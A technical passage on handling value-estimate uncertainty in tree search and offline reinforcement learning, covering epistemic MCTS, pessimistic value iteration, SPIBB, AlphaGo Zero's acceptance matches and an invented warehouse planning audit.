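*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* stores an uncertainty with each leaf estimate and backs it up along with the value. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. For a path of k steps, the variance of the return is

Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} γ^{2j} Var(r_j) + γ^{2k} Var(v)

where r_j is the predicted reward at step j and v is the leaf's value estimate. This formula treats the prediction errors as independent. If the rewards are known, γ = 0.9 and the leaf estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the return three steps earlier has a standard deviation of 0.9³ × 0.2, or 0.15.

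The method averages the standard deviations of all the returns to get an upper limit on a node's uncertainty. If 100 returns each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.2, while treating their errors as independent would give 0.02. The selection rule then uses the node's mean plus β times its uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method on writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, where the agent receives a reward only for a program that works. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. The shortest known solution is a sequence of six memory addresses, and there are about 16 million possible sequences of that length. Two epistemic versions of AlphaZero needed far fewer attempts than the ordinary version. In Deep Sea, where the agent must cross a grid to reach a distant reward, the new method solved 50×50 grids. Ordinary AlphaZero failed on every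 grid, except in one run on the smallest, where its initial data happened to include the solution.

The results depended on how the agent measured uncertainty. One SUBLEQ version counted how often the agent had seen the complete state, while the other counted only how often it had seen the program's effect on an example input. The second version found a correct program much earlier. The method also assumes that the predictor's errors average to zero, so it can miss a consistent overestimate in familiar states.

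These experiments all used a positive β, which makes the agent explore uncertain states. The paper suggests a negative β for more cautious value estimates but doesn't test it.

### Pessimistic estimates

An agent that learns from a fixed set of data can't explore to resolve its doubts. It can instead build a penalty for uncertainty into its value updates, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Jin, Yang and Wang introduced one version, pessimistic value iteration, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). It calculates

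Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + expected value of the next state − Γ(s,a)

where Γ is the penalty, which grows with the uncertainty of each state and action.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short argument for this approach. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π, and let L(π) be a pessimistic estimate that is never higher than V(π). The agent chooses the policy π̂ with the highest L. If π* is the best policy, the agent's loss is

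[V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The second bracket can't be positive, because the agent chose the policy with the highest L. The third can't be positive either, because L never exceeds V. So the loss is at most V(π*) − L(π*), the amount by which the agent underestimates the best policy. Errors in the estimates of other policies don't raise this limit.

In the running example, penalties of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.10 lower the estimates for A, B and C to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10. The agent now plays A instead of B, so it wins 50% of its games instead of 40%. But the penalty also moves the estimate for C further below its true value of 0.6. The actual loss is 0.1, and the limit on the loss is 0.5.

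Too large a penalty can make an agent useless. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) tested two pessimistic methods on a 5×5 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. With one method, the agent planned for the worst environment consistent with its data. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the corner.

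The second method subtracted a penalty for rarely observed actions. With a penalty setting of 0.003, it performed very well on average, although some runs with little data were catastrophic. At 0.004 or above, the agent ignored the goal, as it did with the first method. At 0.002 or below, it behaved almost as if there were no penalty.

### Falling back on a known policy

Laroche and colleagues proposed *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB) for cases where an acceptable policy, the baseline, already exists. The agent counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the agent keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the best action whose count meets the threshold.

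Suppose the baseline plays A 75% of the time, B 5% and C 20%, and the data contain 100 games. The baseline won about half of its 75 games with A, four of its five with B and 12 of its 20 with C. The true win rates are 50% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C. An agent that trusted the observed averages would always play B and win only 40% of the time. With a threshold of ten games, SPIBB leaves B at 5% and moves the rest to C, which raises the true win rate from 51.5% to 59%.

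The guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the new policy may therefore not be an improvement. If the baseline is worth 0.4 and ζ is 0.1, the guarantee allows the new policy to be worth as little as 0.3.

A useful guarantee can require an enormous amount of data. According to the formula in *More for Less* (2023), the threshold should be

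(32 V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

where V_max is the largest possible value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 33 million observations. This ignores the improvement that the agent expects according to its data, which reduces the slack.

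Thresholds such as 10 or 20 were enough in the experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each test and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary training sometimes produced catastrophic policies even with large data sets, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe on the grid and nearly optimal with large data sets.

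SPIBB was also tested with a neural network on a simulated helicopter. Because the same state rarely recurs in this task, the program counted similar states instead. Ordinary training produced policies that were worse than the baseline on average. With a count threshold of at least 8, SPIBB improved both average performance and performance in the worst 10% of runs.

SPIBB can fail when both the threshold and the data set are small. It can also be too cautious when the baseline is poor, since it keeps copying the baseline's bad actions until it has enough data about them. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the fixed threshold with a limit that allows smaller changes where uncertainty is higher, which significantly improved performance. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini,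 Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) built the fallback rule into tree search and proved that the resulting policy approaches SPIBB's as the number of simulations increases.

### Acceptance matches

A developer can also keep the old predictor until a new one passes a test. AlphaGo Zero ran such a test after every 1,000 training steps. The new network played 400 games against the best network so far, with 1,600 simulations per move, and began generating the training games only if it won more than 55%. Silver and colleagues chose this threshold "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

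If two players are equally strong, the standard error of the win rate over 400 independent games is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is therefore two standard errors above a 50% win rate. The table shows how often a new network would pass.

| True win rate of the new network | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

A network that is only slightly better usually fails the test, but the next version soon gets another chance. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a network that is no better will pass by chance. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run had 700,000 steps, enough for about 700 matches. If none of the new networks had been better than the one they faced, about 14 would still have passed.

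Like a high rating, a pass gives almost no information about rare states. A kind of position that occurs in one game in 10,000 has only a 4% chance of occurring in 400 games. If a network plays 400 games without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. The two networks may also share a weakness that neither has learned to exploit. The developer should therefore also test new networks on known failures.

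*SNPL* (2025) uses a stricter acceptance test for policies learned from existing data. For each candidate policy, it calculates lower confidence bounds on the changes in several measures that the developer wants to protect. It chooses the candidate with the highest estimated value among those whose bounds are all above zero, and returns the baseline if none qualifies. It corrects the bounds because the same data helped to select the candidates.

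### A worked audit

This warehouse example and its numbers are invented. A planning agent assigns carts to collect goods and decides when delivery trucks leave. It can reassign a cart a minute later, but it can't call back a truck. The value of a state is the probability that an order arrives on time. The search starts each new node at the learned estimate with a prior weight of 50, then plays the episode to the end in an accurate simulator.

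The tester samples 1,000 states at each of three depths and obtains reference values by playing 400 episodes from each state.

| Depth | Mean error, all states | Mean error, selected branches | Typical error | Best action ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 5 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 0.16 | 19% |
| 10 | +0.03 | +0.15 | 0.25 | 34% |

The estimate is nearly unbiased overall, but at depth ten it is 0.15 too high on the branches the search selects. Near the root, its typical error is 0.07, which makes it about as accurate as the average of 50 simulated episodes, so a weight of 50 is reasonable there. It is only as accurate as the average of about ten episodes at depth five and about four at depth ten.

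Next, the tester varies the prior weight and the number of simulations. For each setting, the table gives the share of 5,000 test orders that arrive on time. Differences of less than about two percentage points may be due to chance.

| Prior weight | 200 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 5,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 70% | 74% |
| 10 | 72% | 75% | 78% |
| 50 | 71% | 70% | 66% |

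With a weight of 50, more search makes the results worse, so the tester rules out relying fully on the estimate. With a weight of 10, the agent does better at every search length than it does without the estimate, and it keeps improving with more search. The tester therefore chooses a weight of 10 for assigning carts and, where time allows, runs 5,000 simulations to search deeper. A wrong assignment does little harm, because the agent can correct it when it next plans.

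The tester then looks for failures and finds that the predictor greatly overrates plans that send two trucks to the same loading bay. These plans almost always fail. They come up in only one in 2,000 ordinary orders, but the search chooses such a plan once in every 150 truck departures because the estimates are so high.

Suppose a successful early departure gains 1 unit and a failed one loses 500. Early departures are then worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 501, or about 0.2%, fail. With these plans, at least about 0.7% of them fail, so each early departure loses more than 2 units on average. The tester therefore decides not to rely on the estimate for trucks, and the agent follows the warehouse's existing departure rule.

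Retraining on the failed plans might fix the problem. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%, the tester would then need about 1,500 departures in a row without a failure, all selected by the new search. If a failed departure lost only as much as a good one gained, the agent could tolerate failures in up to half of all cases, and a much smaller test would be enough.
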